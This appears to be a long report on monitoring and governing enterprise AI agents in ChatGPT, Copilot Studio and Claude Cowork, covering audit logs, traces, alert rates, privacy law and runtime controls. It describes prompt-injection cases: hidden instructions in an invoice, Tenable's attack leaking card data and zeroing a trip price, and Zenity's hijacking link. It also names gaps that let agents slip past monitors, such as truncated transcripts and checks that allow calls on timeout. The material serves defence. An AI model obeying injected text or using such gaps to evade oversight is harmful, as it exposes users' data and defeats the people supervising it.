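An audit log records events such as a changed setting or a new member of a group. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's Compliance API provides a log of every change to every agent. The exported logs also cover the creation, change and deletion of triggers. If a sales agent sends 300 unexpected emails on Tuesday morning, the log might show that a co-editor published a new version at 16:40 on Monday, so the central team would know whom to ask.

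In Claude Enterprise, organisation owners can download an audit log of the past 180 days. It covers events such as sign-ins, invitations and changes to who can see a project. It identifies chats by ID and omits their titles and content, according to Anthropic.

A log of changes can't show whether a change was right. Hyrax's *Anthropic's Compliance API Logs Claude Code Sessions, Half a Story* (2026), a vendor's blog post, makes the related objection that activity records can't confirm whether anyone properly granted the access an agent used. The audit log may show that Maya connected her agent to the finance folder at 09:15, but not whether the person responsible for the finance data agreed, since that would have happened in an email or a meeting. A company with a deployment pipeline can record some of this missing information by having approvers write down their reasons when they accept a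 request.

### What a trace contains

OpenAI's logs for workspace agents record when each run starts and whether it finishes or fails. They also record the messages the agent writes, the request and completion of each connector call, and each time the agent reads or changes its memory.

If an agent followed the hidden instruction in the supplier's invoice to forward the last twenty invoices, a trace of that run would show that it opened the supplier's email and then sent a message to an outside address. An investigator would also want to see the hidden text, to confirm that the agent was following an outsider and not a badly worded instruction from its builder. OpenAI lists "connector-call metadata" among the data it stores about agents, but this metadata may not include everything a connector returned. A central team can check whether traces include such text by planting a harmless hidden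 instruction in a test email and looking for it.

In Copilot Studio, the trace is a conversation transcript in Dataverse. Pluto found that it contains more than the user sees, including which messages came from a sub-agent. It also contains the model's stated reasons for choosing a tool, with word-for-word quotations from the tool's description. If the operator of an MCP server changes a description to mislead the agent, the transcript may therefore preserve the new wording. The stated reasons are useful evidence, but they don't prove what caused the choice.

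According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, a transcript of a session on an employee's own machine contains the employee's prompts, Claude's answers, the tool calls, and the text that the tools returned. It omits Claude's reasoning, the system prompt (the standing instructions behind the conversation) and the tool descriptions, so it would not show the new wording if an MCP tool's description changed.

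Claude's transcripts also replace images and PDFs with a short placeholder. If the supplier's invoice reached Claude as a PDF, an investigator would see that Claude had read a document and what it did next, but would need the original file to see the hidden instruction. The interface also cuts each tool result to 10,000 bytes unless the person fetching it asks for more, so an investigator could miss an instruction at the end of a long email chain.

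Anthropic builds these transcripts from the requests that reach its servers. They show what someone asked Claude to do and what Claude returned, not everything that happened on the computer. If Claude runs a script that deletes 400 files and prints "done", the transcript contains the command and the word "done".

### Whether the logs include Claude Cowork

Anthropic's audit logs, Compliance API and data exports used to leave out Cowork activity, according to a copy of its support page from 31 March 2026. On that page, Anthropic told organisations that need audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work.

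That has changed for some records. Anthropic's support page now says that the Compliance API captures Cowork sessions on desktop, web and mobile. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announces this as a beta for Enterprise customers. According to Hyrax, the part that returns sessions from employees' own machines launched on 11 August 2026. But the list of events in Anthropic's audit-log download includes none for Cowork, so a company that relies on the download alone probably still has no record of what staff did there. Anthropic's *Compliance API* calls the download "significantly narrower" and advises customers to use the API for regular monitoring.

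Anthropic records sessions on employees' machines only while the Compliance API is on. If a company gives staff access to Cowork in June and turns on the API in October, it can't recover transcripts of the local sessions in between. Anthropic's course for administrators therefore recommends turning on recording before anyone gets access.

A company can also have Cowork stream events to its own monitoring tools through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending such data. The events cover tool calls, connected folders, skills, errors, estimated costs, and whether a person approved an action. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, all events that follow from one prompt carry the same identifier, so an investigator can trace everything Claude did in response to it.

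No OpenTelemetry events are sent until an administrator enters the address of a collector, the program that receives them. In current versions, the events leave out the text of prompts, answers and tool inputs unless the company turns on content capture with a policy on employees' devices. The policy has no effect on scheduled tasks that run unattended in the cloud, which always send events without that text. To see what Claude read and wrote in those tasks, the central team has to fetch the transcript through the Compliance API. Anthropic says that OpenTelemetry doesn't replace audit logging for compliance purposes.

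### How late the records arrive

OpenAI writes compliance events into files that each cover about ten minutes. It says 99% of events are in a file within 30 minutes of happening. Nobody can edit a file afterwards, which matters if an administrator is under investigation.

OpenAI promises to deliver each event at least once, so some may arrive twice. Each event has an identifier, which the customer's software has to use to discard repeats. Otherwise, a team might count 1,020 emails from an agent that sent 1,000.

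Software that fetches Claude transcripts can also miss some. For example, a session that ended at 13:59 may still be processing when the software checks at 14:00. If the next check covers only activity since 14:00, it will miss that session, and so will every later check. Anthropic advises having each check cover activity from a few minutes before the previous check began, and removing the duplicates.

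| Record | Usual delay | Default retention |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT compliance logs | Under 30 minutes for 99% of events | 30 days |
| Copilot Studio transcripts | About 30 minutes after the session ends | 30 days |
| Claude transcripts from employees' machines | Minutes | 6 years |

The Copilot Studio figures come from Pluto. The transcript delay starts only when a session ends, so a two-hour session would have no transcript until two and a half hours after it began.

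To illustrate what a delay costs, suppose an agent runs every five minutes and someone changes it so that each run emails a customer's record to a stranger. If the record of the first bad run takes the full 30 minutes to arrive, the agent can finish about six runs (30 ÷ 5) before anyone could know. More generally, if D is the delay, R the time until a person reacts and T the time between runs, then

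runs before anyone intervenes ≈ (D + R) ÷ T

In practice R is often the larger number. If the alert arrives at 17:00 on Friday and someone reads it at 09:00 on Monday, R is 64 hours and the agent completes another 768 runs. Shortening the log delay from 30 minutes to 3 would have prevented five or six runs. Having someone on duty over the weekend, or letting software suspend the agent when certain alerts arrive, would have prevented hundreds.

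Some checks avoid the delay. Anthropic offers inference hooks, which send each prompt to a server that the customer runs, and the server can refuse the prompt before Claude receives it. A parameter constraint in ChatGPT can stop an email to an unapproved address before it is sent. Both depend on rules set in advance, so companies still need logs for cases nobody anticipated, which are harder to recognise.

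### How many alarms are false

Companies usually send logs to a SIEM, a system that collects security records from many products and raises alerts. If a company's agents make 100,000 runs a day, even a detector that wrongly flags only one harmless run in 1,000 would raise about 100 false alarms a day.

How much an alarm is worth depends on how many runs are really harmful. Let N be the number of runs, b the number of harmful ones, d the share of those that the detector catches and f its false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is then

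b × d ÷ (b × d + (N − b) × f)

With five harmful runs a day and a detector that catches 80% of them, four of about 104 daily alarms are real, or just under 4%. At ten minutes each, checking every alarm takes more than 17 hours a day, which requires at least two people. Most people in that job would start closing alarms without reading them, much as employees may approve write actions out of habit.

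The 100 false alarms probably won't be spread evenly across agents. An agent that runs every five minutes does nearly the same thing 288 times a day, so a detector that misjudges it once may misjudge it all day. A team that groups alarms by agent might find that all 100 come from six agents, and that checking one trace from each is enough. The risk is that once someone has marked an agent as harmless, an attacker who takes control of it is less likely to be noticed.

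Narrow rules raise fewer alerts than a detector that looks for anything unusual. One such rule flags an agent that sends mail to a domain it has never written to before, and a reviewer can check that alert in seconds. In the course for administrators, Anthropic says that a record no one reviews "isn't actually a control", and recommends sending the Compliance API's records to a place where a named person already reviews security logs. A company without such a person needs to find one before choosing a detector.

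### Whose name the log shows

A system that an agent connects to usually logs the account that made the request. Whether that account belongs to the person who asked depends on the agent's acting identity. Suppose a colleague asks Maya's agent for a customer's record:

| Acting identity | Name in the database's log | What the log leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| End-user credentials | The colleague | Whether the colleague searched personally or the agent did |
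| Builder's credentials | Maya | Who was asking |
| Agent-owned account | The service account | Who was asking, and which agent, if several share the account |

When an agent uses its builder's credentials, the database's log attributes everyone's lookups to the builder, and nobody would notice the error. If 30 colleagues look up 400 customers through Maya's agent in a week, the log shows that Maya opened 400 records, some perhaps at night or while she was on holiday. A security analyst might think her password was stolen, or suspect her of collecting customer data before leaving the company. The log also doesn't identify a colleague who uses the agent to look up an ex-partner's address. Agents in Slack are especially prone to this problem because they need shared connections.

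To find the person, an investigator has to match the database's log with the agent's trace. The log shows that Maya's account read customer 4471 at 10:02:07. If the traces show only one run then, the person who started it made the request. If three colleagues were using the agent in the same minute, the time isn't enough, and the investigator needs a trace that includes the customer number. OpenAI's logs record when an agent requests a connector call and how it signs in to the connector, which should help, but a central team should try the match with a test record before it has to investigate a real case.

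The two logs may also be kept for different lengths of time. OpenAI's compliance logs last 30 days, as do Copilot Studio's transcripts by default. If the database keeps its log for a year and someone notices the lookups after two months, the traces are gone and the database log names only Maya. OpenAI tells customers who need longer retention to download the logs continuously and store them themselves. A company that allows builder's credentials should keep its traces at least as long as the logs of the systems its agents reach.

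### Who can read the records

A record detailed enough to clear Maya also contains what 30 colleagues typed and how the agent replied. If employees ask an HR agent about sick leave, a pregnancy or a dispute with a manager, the trace stores those conversations as readable text.

Pluto found that some Copilot Studio roles granted for other reasons also let people read these records. Members of the Support User role, common among support staff, can read every conversation transcript in an environment. Members of the System Customizer role, often given to developers, can read all screenshots from computer use, although Microsoft describes the role as suitable for people who customise the system but not its data. A developer with no access to payroll could therefore open screenshots of an agent working in the payroll system.

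Passwords can end up in the transcripts too. Pluto had an agent type a test password into a web form. The password appeared as dots in the browser and the screenshot, but the transcript included the model's notes on its own steps, which contained the password as typed. Pluto found no setting to prevent this. If an agent has to type a password into a form, everyone in the Support User role can read it in the transcript until the transcript expires.

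Screenshots have no expiry date. Pluto found no screen in Copilot Studio for scheduling their deletion, so administrators have to use the database's general tools. Pluto also provides a query that lists everyone whose role gives access to either kind of record. A central team could run it each month and check whether each person listed needs to read other people's conversations.

The same problem arises in Claude. Anthropic warns that passwords and personal data are not masked in the transcripts. According to its support page, companies can't yet delete sessions from employees' machines through the Compliance API. If someone pastes a password into Cowork, the company can't remove that one session and should change the password. Copying the logs into a SIEM also lets everyone who can search it search the conversations. Even without content, Cowork's OpenTelemetry events always include employees'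 email addresses and the paths of the folders they connect. A path such as "Redundancies/2027/Berlin" could reveal planned job cuts.

### What employees know about it

Employees may have no way of noticing that their use is recorded, because Anthropic captures Cowork sessions on its servers and the company installs nothing on the employee's computer. When someone deletes a conversation in Claude's add-ins for Word, Excel or Google Docs, it disappears from their screen and they will reasonably believe it's gone, but the company can still retrieve the captured copy until its retention period ends.

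Employees can suspect surveillance even when managers aren't reading their messages. Help Net Security reports that when Houston Methodist, a hospital, used AI to find patterns in staff emails, a doctor assumed that management was reading his. It wasn't, but staff needed a year with the system before they trusted that it showed patterns across groups and left individuals' messages alone. Traces of agent runs are more personal than these patterns, because an investigator has to be able to connect a run to a person.

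In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation limits how employers can collect, use and keep such records. Under Article 5, an employer may collect personal data only for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not later use it in ways incompatible with them. It may keep data that identifies people only for as long as those purposes require. Article 13 requires the employer to tell people the purposes and how long it will keep the data, or how it will decide how long.

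Suppose a company tells its staff that it records agent runs to investigate security incidents, and a manager then asks for the traces to see which of two support workers needs more help from the agent. The company would have trouble arguing that this new purpose is compatible with the one it announced. Managers could also ask for per-person usage figures, such as those in Claude's Analytics API, for the same reason. A company that only wants to know which teams use agents can give managers team totals instead.

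The rule on keeping data no longer than necessary also applies to default retention periods. Anthropic stores transcripts from employees' machines for six years unless the company sets its own period, and few companies could show that they need a record of somebody's questions about parental leave for that long. Shortening the period also deletes evidence needed in slow investigations. Anthropic applies one period to the whole organisation, so if the works council and the security team settle on 90 days, the security team can keep older traces only by copying them out beforehand, and it then has to justify that archive to the staff as well.

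## Permitted steps that add up to a violation

Usage records mostly show what an agent did after it has finished. Roles, environments and connector rules act earlier, but almost all of them judge one request or one setting at a time. An agent can therefore do harm through steps that the company permits individually. The argument that these controls can't be enough runs as follows:

- An access check judges one request. It establishes whether an account may take an action, and ignores what the agent did before.
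- Many harms lie in a sequence of requests. An agent may read the customer list and may email people outside the company, but it shouldn't email them the customer list.
- An agent chooses its sequence while it runs, partly on the basis of text that other people wrote.
- A harmful sequence can therefore pass every check.

Data policies are a partial exception because they forbid some combinations of connectors. But they forbid a combination regardless of what the agent has read, and they cover one agent at a time.

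The harm happens when the agent sends the email, so a check at that step could stop it, but only if the check can detect that the text came from the customer list. A check based only on the account and the action can't do this, because neither shows where the text came from.

Review in advance also can't cover every sequence of steps the agent might choose. An agent with six tools that takes five steps has 6⁵ = 7,776 possible sequences, not counting the values it can put into each step. Most are pointless, but a reviewer who asks 50 test questions sees at most 50 sequences. An outsider can use prompt injection to influence which sequence the agent takes.

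The argument shows that harmful sequences can get through, but not how often they do. Removing a permission still blocks every sequence that needs it, so an agent that can't send mail can't mail anyone a customer list. A company could keep removing permissions until no harmful sequence remained, but the agent would probably be of little use by then.

### Rules that take the path into account

Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) state the argument mathematically in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*. They report no experiments, and two of them work at Kyvvu, which develops the kind of software they recommend.

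They call the sequence of steps in one run its path. Each step has a type, an input and an output, and may be a call to a language model, a call to a tool or a hand-off to another agent. Let P be the path so far and x the step that agent A wants to take next. Σ is a shared record of relevant facts about all the company's agents, such as which of them have opened confidential data. A rule is then a function

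π(A, P, x, Σ) = probability that taking step x breaks the rule

The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce a decision later. Access control is a special case:

π(A, P, x, Σ) = 0 if the type of x is in Allowed(A), and 1 otherwise

P and Σ don't appear on the right-hand side. Suppose an agent emails a colleague on Monday after reading the canteen menu, and emails the same colleague on Tuesday after reading the salary list. The agent and the type of step are the same on both days, so the rule gives the same result, and no role can allow Monday's email while blocking Tuesday's.

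A rule based on the agent's earlier steps can detect a violation made up of permitted steps. Kaptein and colleagues propose one that scores any message to an outsider by the most sensitive data the agent has read in that run. If the scale goes up to 4 and the agent has opened a level 3 file, the message scores 0.75. If the agent has read only the canteen menu, at level 0, the message scores 0. The rule takes little compute because the platform stores only one number per run, but somebody must first assign a level to every data source.

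Combining many such rules can cause false alarms. The chance that a step breaks at least one of them is

v = 1 − (1 − π₁) × (1 − π₂) × … × (1 − πₙ)

if the rules are independent of each other. Ten rules that each score a step at 0.05 give v ≈ 0.40, so a platform that stops anything above 0.3 would stop a step that no single rule finds suspicious. Kaptein and colleagues therefore recommend running new rules first in a mode that only flags steps. They also admit that the scores in Kyvvu's own product express how serious a concern is, and that nobody has compared them with actual rates of violation.

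### Two compliant agents and one leak

Suppose a bank's deal team is advising on the secret takeover of a company called Brandt. The bank's traders could profit by buying Brandt shares before the announcement, so a rule called an information barrier keeps them from learning what the deal team knows.

Priya, on the deal team, builds an agent that reads deal files and adds errands to an office-wide list. Tom, in office services, builds an agent that emails the day's list to 300 colleagues every evening, including 40 traders. On Tuesday Priya's agent reads the Brandt file and adds "Courier for Brandt share purchase agreement, signing Thursday" to the list, and that evening Tom's agent emails it to everyone.

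| Step | Account | Why the check passes |
|---|---|---|
| Priya's agent reads the Brandt file | Priya | The deal team may read deal files |
| Priya's agent adds a line to the list | Priya | All staff may edit the list |
| Tom's agent reads the list | Tom | All staff may read the list |
| Tom's agent emails 300 colleagues | Tom | Tom may email colleagues |

Nobody attacked either agent. Both pass a data policy that puts files, lists and mail in the same group, and a rule that limits mail to the company's own domain would also allow the message. A reviewer who tested each agent separately would find that it did its job. If Priya had to approve each new line, she would see a courier booking and probably agree, because she doesn't know that Tom's agent exists. An investigator could reconstruct the leak from the traces, but only after the traders had read the leaked information.

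The bank could search its inventory for places where one agent writes and another reads. With 400 agents there are 400 × 399 = 159,600 ordered pairs, which a computer can compare quickly. But in an office where everyone uses the same few lists and channels, most agents will connect to most others, and the search can only identify possible leaks, not actual ones.

Kaptein and colleagues use a similar case, in which an agent on the advisory side of a bank reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to an agent on the trading side. Their shared record Σ shows that the first agent has opened data behind the barrier, so a rule can block the hand-off. Priya's and Tom's agents never contact each other, so catching their leak would also require the line on the list to be marked as deal information in the record.

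### A travel agent that gave away a trip

In *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), researchers at the security company Tenable built an AI travel agent without writing code and filled a SharePoint file with invented customers and card details. With a few typed requests, they got the agent to reveal several customers' card details and change the price of a trip to zero.

The researchers had given the agent restrictive instructions, but these couldn't enforce anything. The lookup action they had chosen returned one reservation per call, so the agent made several calls and combined the results in one answer. Customers needed to be able to edit their bookings, and the edit action covered every field, including the price.

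Tenable's result is weaker evidence that permitted steps can add up to a violation than the bank's leak would be. Showing a customer someone else's reservation was already a violation at the first call, and changing the price took only one step. Better checks on individual requests would have prevented both. For example, a tool could return only the signed-in customer's booking, and the edit action could block changes to the price. Tenable recommends limiting write access to specific fields and splitting up data stores.

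### An agent that the employee never meant to build

Zenity Labs, the research arm of another security company, found that a crafted link could make ChatGPT's agent builder create an agent under the account of the employee who clicked it. According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, the new agent reused the permissions the employee had already given to connected apps. The outsider who wrote the link could then control the agent.

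OpenAI says that the workspace's ordinary identity, role, app and connector controls govern access for workspace agents. In Zenity's case, these controls were present and allowed every step:

- The employee had signed in, so the request came from a valid account.
- The employee's role included building agents.
- The employee had connected an app such as Gmail earlier, so ChatGPT showed no new consent screen.
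- Builders may turn off ChatGPT's approval prompts, and the link's instructions did so in the employee's name.

This is the confused deputy again, because the agent builder combined an outsider's instructions with the employee's authority.

The flaw was an ordinary software bug, and OpenAI could fix it without changing how its roles work. Zenity reported it to OpenAI on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Fixes ChatGPT Agent Flaw*. The fix removed the part of the link that carried the instructions. Zenity's *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026) made the flaw public on 23 July. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked* reports that nobody detected any abuse. A narrow Builder role would have helped even before the fix, because the attack worked only on employees with access to workspace agents.

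### Rules based on what someone has already read

Long before AI agents existed, security researchers proposed rules that depend on what a user has already accessed. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) models the duty of analysts at financial firms not to learn the secrets of two competing clients. It groups the files about each company into a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies into a conflict-of-interest class. A new analyst may open any dataset. Once she has opened Oil Company A's, she can't open Oil Company B's, but she can still open Bank A's.

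Brewer and Nash also describe a leak like the one between Priya's and Tom's agents. One analyst may read about Oil Company A and Bank A, and another about Oil Company B and Bank A. If the first copies a note about Oil Company A into Bank A's files, the second can read it. They prevent this with a rule that people may write to a dataset only if they can't read identifiable information in any other company's dataset. Under that rule, Priya's agent couldn't write to the office list, because it can read the Brandt file.

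Sandhu (1992), in *A Lattice Interpretation of the Chinese Wall Policy*, points out that the write rule stops anyone who has read two companies' files from writing anything at all. He proposes applying the rule to each running program instead of to the person, so that a consultant can work for two clients by using a separate program for each. For agents, this would mean a fresh run with an empty memory for each client. A run for Brandt could write to Brandt's own files but still not to the office list, so the deal team would have to book its couriers some other way.

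Kessler's *On the Chinese Wall Model* (1992) loosens the write rule and adds new walls as information moves. In the bank, this would presumably let Priya's agent write to the list and then close the list to the traders, who need it for their own work.

The system also has to keep one history for each person. Brewer and Nash warn against keeping a separate history for each program a person uses, since an analyst could then open Oil Company A's files with one program and Oil Company B's with another. The same would happen if a platform kept a separate history for each agent. If 30 colleagues use Maya's agent with her credentials, they all share her history. Once one of them opens a client's files, the system records that Maya opened them and stops the other 29 from using the agent to open a competitor's.

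Someone also has to sort every file by company, record which companies compete, and update both after each merger. A support worker who turns off sign-in for convenience won't do that. A central team might do it for a deal department, where the law may require it anyway, but probably not for the whole company.

### Tracking where data came from

Brewer and Nash's write rule assumes that whatever someone writes may contain anything they can read. A finer method labels each piece of data and carries the label over to whatever the agent makes from it. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) lists several research systems that take a similar approach. FIDES labels data by how confidential and how trustworthy it is, and its agent chooses steps that respect the labels. CaMeL takes the plan from a trusted source and keeps it separate from outside content, so an email can supply a value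 for a step but can't add a step.

The labels also have to last between runs. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes labelling every item in an agent's memory, so that the agent doesn't treat a summary of a hostile web page as a trusted fact weeks later. In the bank, the courier line would carry a label from the Brandt file, Tom's agent would apply that label to its email, and the platform could block the email to the traders.

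The main drawback is false alarms, because a model's answer may draw on anything it has read. Suppose 2% of items carry a confidential label, and an agent reads 40 items to answer a question but uses only three. At least one of the 40 has a label in 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ ≈ 55% of cases, so a cautious system restricts more than half of all answers. But at least one of the three items it used has a label in only about 6% of cases, so nearly nine in ten of these restrictions are unnecessary. Another system on the list, RTBAS, tries to work out which earlier content influenced a step, using methods such as asking a second language model, which can also be wrong.

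Builders can't add this tracking themselves, because the agent software has to carry the labels through every step, and the mailboxes, lists and databases it writes to have to carry them too. Zou and colleagues want a separate layer beneath the agent, because existing governance tools often run in the same process as the agent they are supposed to control. On a managed platform, only the vendor could install such a layer.

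### Learning which sequences are normal

AgentGuardian learns rules from ordinary use, so people don't have to write them. It records an agent's runs during a trial period and draws a graph of the agent's tools, with an arrow from one tool to another if the second directly followed the first in at least one run. After the trial, the agent may move from one tool to another only along these arrows. The system also learns patterns for each tool's inputs, such as file names, and for conditions such as working hours.

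Abaev and colleagues tested the system on a research assistant and an IT support application. For each, they used 60 normal runs to learn the rules, then tested 40 more normal runs and 10 with bad inputs. Across both applications, the system caught 18 of the 20 bad runs and wrongly stopped 8 of the 80 normal ones. It also stopped six other normal runs in which the agent's own model made a mistake, such as inventing a file name. At those rates, a help desk with 200 questions a day would have about 20 runs wrongly stopped each day and 15 more stopped because of the model's mistakes. With only 20 bad runs, the true share of missed violations could be anywhere from about 1% to 32%.

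The test also provides little evidence about whether the system catches permitted steps that add up to harm. The researchers' printed examples of bad inputs are mostly malformed email addresses, or IT requests with a suspicious system command added, which a check on a single request could also catch. Priya's agent reads deal files and writes to the list every day, so its graph would include both steps and the arrow between them, and the system would treat the leak as normal behaviour.

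A company that learns rules from an agent's runs has to collect clean examples instead of writing the rules itself. Rules learned from ten runs accepted almost any text, and an agent that runs once a week would take more than a year to complete 60. The company also has to be sure that nobody misused the agent during the trial.

Someone must then check the result. Abaev and colleagues publish a learned rule meant to limit an agent to text files in two folders, but as printed, one of its alternatives matches a text file in any folder. Few builders without programming training would notice the error.

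### Checking each tool call while the agent runs

Copilot Studio can check each tool call with an outside security service, such as Microsoft Defender, before the call runs. Microsoft says the service receives the user's recent messages, the outputs of earlier tools, the proposed tool and its input values. The service then allows or blocks the call, and after a block the agent stops and tells the user. Because the check can take earlier steps into account, this managed platform already has a partial version of the path rules that Kaptein and colleagues want.

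Microsoft gives the example of a finance agent that processes emailed invoices. A hostile email contains hidden instructions to search the agent's documents for sensitive information and send it to the attacker. Defender checks the planned search together with the email that prompted it, and blocks the search. Microsoft describes two other scenarios but gives no figures on how many attacks Defender catches or how many harmless calls it blocks.

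The service has one second to answer. If it doesn't, the agent goes ahead by default, though an administrator can choose to block the call instead. Suppose an agent makes 8 tool calls per run and 200 runs a day, and 0.5% of answers come late. About 8 calls a day would then run unchecked under the default, while blocking would stop about 8 runs a day just because an answer was late (200 × (1 − 0.995⁸)). Kaptein and colleagues consider blocking the only acceptable default where regulation demands guarantees. For a weekly sales summary, letting the agent go ahead is probably fine.

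There are other gaps:

- Copilot Studio skips the check for classic agents, which don't use generative orchestration.
- The service can only allow or block a whole call, according to CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector*, so it can't remove one confidential line from an otherwise harmless email.
- The check comes before a tool runs, not after. If an agent reads a record and shows it in the chat without calling another tool, the service never sees the record. Trent, in *Runtime Protection for Agents*, a commentator's blog post, says that Defender now also checks what tools return, but only on servers registered with Agent 365.

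Builders have nothing to set up, which is an advantage over labelling files or collecting 60 clean runs. Administrators have to register an application in Microsoft Entra, set up its credentials, and enter matching details in both the Power Platform and Defender admin sites. Microsoft's *Enable Defender real-time agent protection during runtime* rates the effort as medium because two teams have to cooperate.

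Companies can easily leave the setup incomplete. According to Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime*, Defender still blocks suspicious calls if the Microsoft 365 connector isn't connected, but no alerts appear in its portal, so the security team may never learn of an attack. Microsoft also explains that companies can't choose which data the service receives, and that an outside provider may store employees' conversations in another region. In February 2026, Microsoft's documentation still called the feature a preview not meant for live use.

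For the bank, the check would probably come too late or miss the leak. When Priya's agent adds the courier line, Defender can see that the agent has just read a deal file, but adding an errand to an internal list doesn't look like an attack. When Tom's agent sends its email, Defender receives the text of the list, but nothing in the data Microsoft describes would show that one line came from a file the traders mustn't see.

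## Controls left off, agents without owners and agents outside the platform

A control governs only the agents to which a company has applied it. The finance department's agents may pass every tool call to Defender for checking while the support team's agents, in another environment, pass none. The share of all agents that a control reaches is its coverage:

coverage = share of agents on the managed platform × share of those with the control switched on

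Suppose staff have built 1,000 agents, 700 of them on the managed platform, and administrators have blocked builder's credentials in environments that hold 500 of the 700. A central team that counts from its inventory will calculate that the block covers 71% of agents (500 ÷ 700). It actually covers 50%, because the inventory leaves out the 300 agents built elsewhere.

### Ten common mistakes and their controls

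Microsoft names at least one countermeasure for each of the ten common mistakes on its February 2026 list. The table lists the main countermeasures and who has to act before they work.

| Mistake | Control that would have caught it | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| The whole company, or a large group, can use the agent | Sharing limits in a managed environment | Administrator |
| The agent doesn't ask users to sign in | Data policy that requires sign-in | Administrator |
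| The agent sends risky web requests | Data policy on the HTTP connector | Administrator |
| The model picks the recipients of the agent's emails | Defender's check on tool calls, or action control on the mail connector (not available for Outlook) | Administrator |
| Nobody uses the agent, or one of its actions or connections | Regular review of the inventory | Administrator |
| The agent uses its builder's credentials | Block on builder's credentials | Administrator |
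| The agent's steps contain a password or key | Azure Key Vault, a separate store for secrets | Builder |
| The agent has MCP tools that nobody reviews | Data policy on MCP servers | Administrator |
| The agent has no instructions | Guidance for builders | Builder |
| The agent has no active owner | Review of the inventory, then quarantine | Administrator |

Microsoft finds more than half of the ten mistakes in the help-desk agent but doesn't list which ones. The missing sign-in and the MCP tool are certain from the agent's description, and broad access and a stored account are likely. If no data policy stops such an agent from going live, Microsoft's ready-made search for agents with no sign-in still finds it, but only if somebody runs the search.

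Microsoft gives no count or percentage for any of the ten mistakes, and published rates are hard to find elsewhere. Security companies publish growth figures, such as the one in Security MEA's *BeyondTrust Data Shows 466.7% Growth in Enterprise AI Agents*, but these don't show whether the new agents require sign-in.

A central team can work out its own rates by running Microsoft's searches and dividing the number of agents each one finds by the number of published agents. It should also check how many agents have more than one fault. If 24 agents lack sign-in and 31 use their builder's credentials, there may be 55 agents with one fault each, or 24 agents with both faults and 7 with one. The second case is much worse, because a stranger with the link to one of those 24 agents gets the builder's access.

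### Protections that are on by default

Simon Maxwell-Stewart of BeyondTrust told TechNadu that the controls that would contain a hijacked agent are usually missing because they are "all opt-in". Companies often have no data policy, he says, so an agent can combine any connectors. They leave environments unmanaged, rarely require approval for new ones, and don't consistently turn on auditing of the underlying data. He also cites the use of builder's credentials, which he calls the default, although Microsoft disputes this for most tools. He gives no figures for how many companies have these gaps.

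Microsoft (2025) made "Secure by Default" one of three themes when it announced new security features for Copilot Studio. Without needing an administrator, Copilot Studio steers builders towards sign-in, scans for injection attempts, and warns builders who turn sign-in off or use their own credentials, both while they build and when they publish.

These accounts are more compatible than they first appear. Apart from the scan, Microsoft's defaults are starting values that a builder can change and warnings that a builder can click past. Builders can't override most of the controls that Maxwell-Stewart describes, and those controls stay off until an administrator turns them on. Pluto Security's *Securing Copilot Studio* likewise finds that the platform leaves most security decisions to the builder, "with permissive settings across most surfaces".

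A warning helps a builder who turned sign-in off for a test and forgot to turn it back on, but it would probably have made no difference to the support worker, who left sign-in off on purpose.

Microsoft has a decent reason not to turn on every control by default, since customers would be angry if a new default blocked the use of builders' credentials and their weekly reports failed. But a company that starts today has no existing agents to break, so it could turn on the strict settings before anyone builds anything and then make exceptions by environment.

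### Controls that need another licence

Some controls stay off because the company hasn't paid for them. Microsoft's *Agent 365 FAQs 13 August 2026* (2026) lists what a Microsoft cloud subscription already includes:

- the registry of agents and an identity for each agent
- basic usage figures
- audit logs
- the power to approve, block, delete or reassign agents
- discovery of AI on employees' devices, and blocking of unapproved agents there

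Other features need an Agent 365 licence for each user. Microsoft sells the licence separately or as part of its Microsoft 365 E7 plan, but doesn't include it in E3 or E5. Microsoft's *Agent 365 FAQs 18 June 2026* (2026) lists advanced usage insights and a map of agents among the paid features.

Agent 365 licences help a company find agents that nobody uses, because the Microsoft 365 admin centre starts counting active users, running time and errors only once the company activates the licences. A company that activates them on 1 October won't have a full 30 days of figures until the end of the month. According to the same documentation, a company needs licences for either Microsoft 365 Copilot or Agent 365 to manage agents in the admin centre at all, which seems to conflict with the list of included features. A company with neither should check that it can use the registry before relying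 on it.

An Agent 365 licence doesn't give an E3 customer the E5 level of Defender or of Purview, Microsoft's product for protecting data, according to Microsoft's *Agent 365 FAQs 1 May 2026* (2026). The searches for the ten mistakes run in Defender, so an E3 customer should check that it can use them.

Once an administrator turns on a managed environment, Microsoft requires a premium licence or purchased capacity for every active user. Copilot Studio licences include managed environments, but Microsoft's July licensing guide (2026) limits this to features related to Copilot Studio.

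Suppose the support team's environment contains one agent and an unrelated room-booking app that 300 people use. To cap the agent's number of viewers, the administrator has to make the environment managed. All 300 people then need a premium licence to book a room, unless the company buys capacity for the app. The administrator could move the app to another environment first, but might leave the cap off instead. Companies used to be able to overlook the licence requirement, which Microsoft stresses isn't new. Microsoft scheduled notices to users without a suitable licence from June 2026.

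### Too few administrators

Even the free controls take staff time. In the admin centre, only people with the AI Administrator or Global Administrator role can approve an agent or give it a new owner. Others can see that 40 requests are waiting but can't act on them.

If 400 builders each submit one agent a month and each review takes 15 minutes, the reviews take 100 hours a month, more than half of a full-time job. Alex Bakker, an analyst at the research firm ISG, told ITPro that IT departments could face considerable overhead just from keeping track of employees' software. Giving more people the AI Administrator role would help. The Global Administrator role would also help, but it gives control over the company's whole Microsoft account, far more than a reviewer needs.

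Janet Worthington of Forrester recommends saving intensive manual reviews for agents that handle sensitive data or take consequential actions. If one request in ten is for such an agent, reviews for the same 400 requests take 10 hours a month, plus the time needed to sort them.

### Dormant and orphaned agents

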